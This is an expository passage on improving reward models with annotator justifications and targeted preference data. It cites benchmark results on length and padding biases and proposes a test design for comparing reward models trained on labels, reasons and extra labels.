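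He and colleagues used the explanations to look for biases in a reward model. From 50 pairs of answers they found six, including biases toward padding, repeating the user's details and stating uncertainty precisely. They added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep rejecting those answers. The table gives accuracy on a test of resistance to such biases, both for this training and for training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data.

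| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The targeted data helped most, but for each model the ordinary data produced more than half as much improvement. It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a bad habit. Here, a language model filtered the candidates. Some principals would welcome an honest range of uncertainty, and they would lose it if a developer removed the reward model's preference for such ranges without asking them.

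### Reasons or more labels?

An extra label is more useful than a justification when the observer can choose which pair of answers to compare. If accurate answers in the data tend to be longer, a developer can write a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one and ask which is better. That choice separates the two objectives without relying on anyone's account of their motives. Extra labels on ordinary pairs mostly won't separate them, because the more accurate answer is usually also the longer one.

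Reasons are more useful when suitable pairs are hard to construct, when expert judgements are scarce, or when answers differ in so many ways that one choice reveals little. Writing a reason may also add little time to the judgement itself. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators must read an average of about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, before writing at most 50 words. Wang, Liu and colleagues add that giving reasons makes annotators judge more carefully. But neither they nor the HelpSteer teams compare reasons with extra labels for the same annotation time, so a developer should run a small trial before paying for reasons on every pair.

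The most useful reasons are specific and comparative. "B is more helpful" adds almost nothing to the label, while "A exceeds the limit" identifies an objective and evidence that someone can check. Annotators should also say in what respect the rejected answer was better, which reveals a trade-off. They could also be asked what would have reversed their choice. If an annotator would have preferred A if it had stayed within the limit, even with the missing name and the hashtags, then the limit decided the choice. For serious faults, annotators should say whether any improvement elsewhere could have made up for them, which distinguishes a low weight from a minimum standard.

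Having annotators choose reasons from a short list makes their answers easier to compare, and an optional sentence lets them add objectives that the developer left out. Machine-written reasons are a reasonable supplement when the principal's tastes are likely to be ordinary. A developer should store them separately so that nobody later mistakes them for the annotators' own.

To find out whether the justifications helped, the developer needs test cases in which cues that usually agree, such as correctness and length, favor different answers. RM-Bench creates these by inserting an error, sometimes a single word, into a correct answer and writing both versions in a short style, a long style and a long style with formatting. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used it to test two ordinary reward models trained on different parts of their data. The models were almost equally accurate when both answers were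 short, picking the correct one 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the model trained on English data and 78.3% for the multilingual one.

A developer can do the same for any objective that appears in the reasons, and should have the principal judge the edited pairs, because the aim is to predict that principal's judgments rather than match a benchmark's standard of quality. Four reward models are worth comparing on these pairs: one trained on labels alone, one on labels and reasons, one on labels and the same reasons shuffled among the pairs, and one on as many extra labels as the annotators could have produced in the time they spent on reasons. With 400 test pairs and accuracy near 80%, the sampling error on each model's accuracy is about 2 percentage points, so detecting a gain as small as the one from recording strength of preference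 would require a much larger test.
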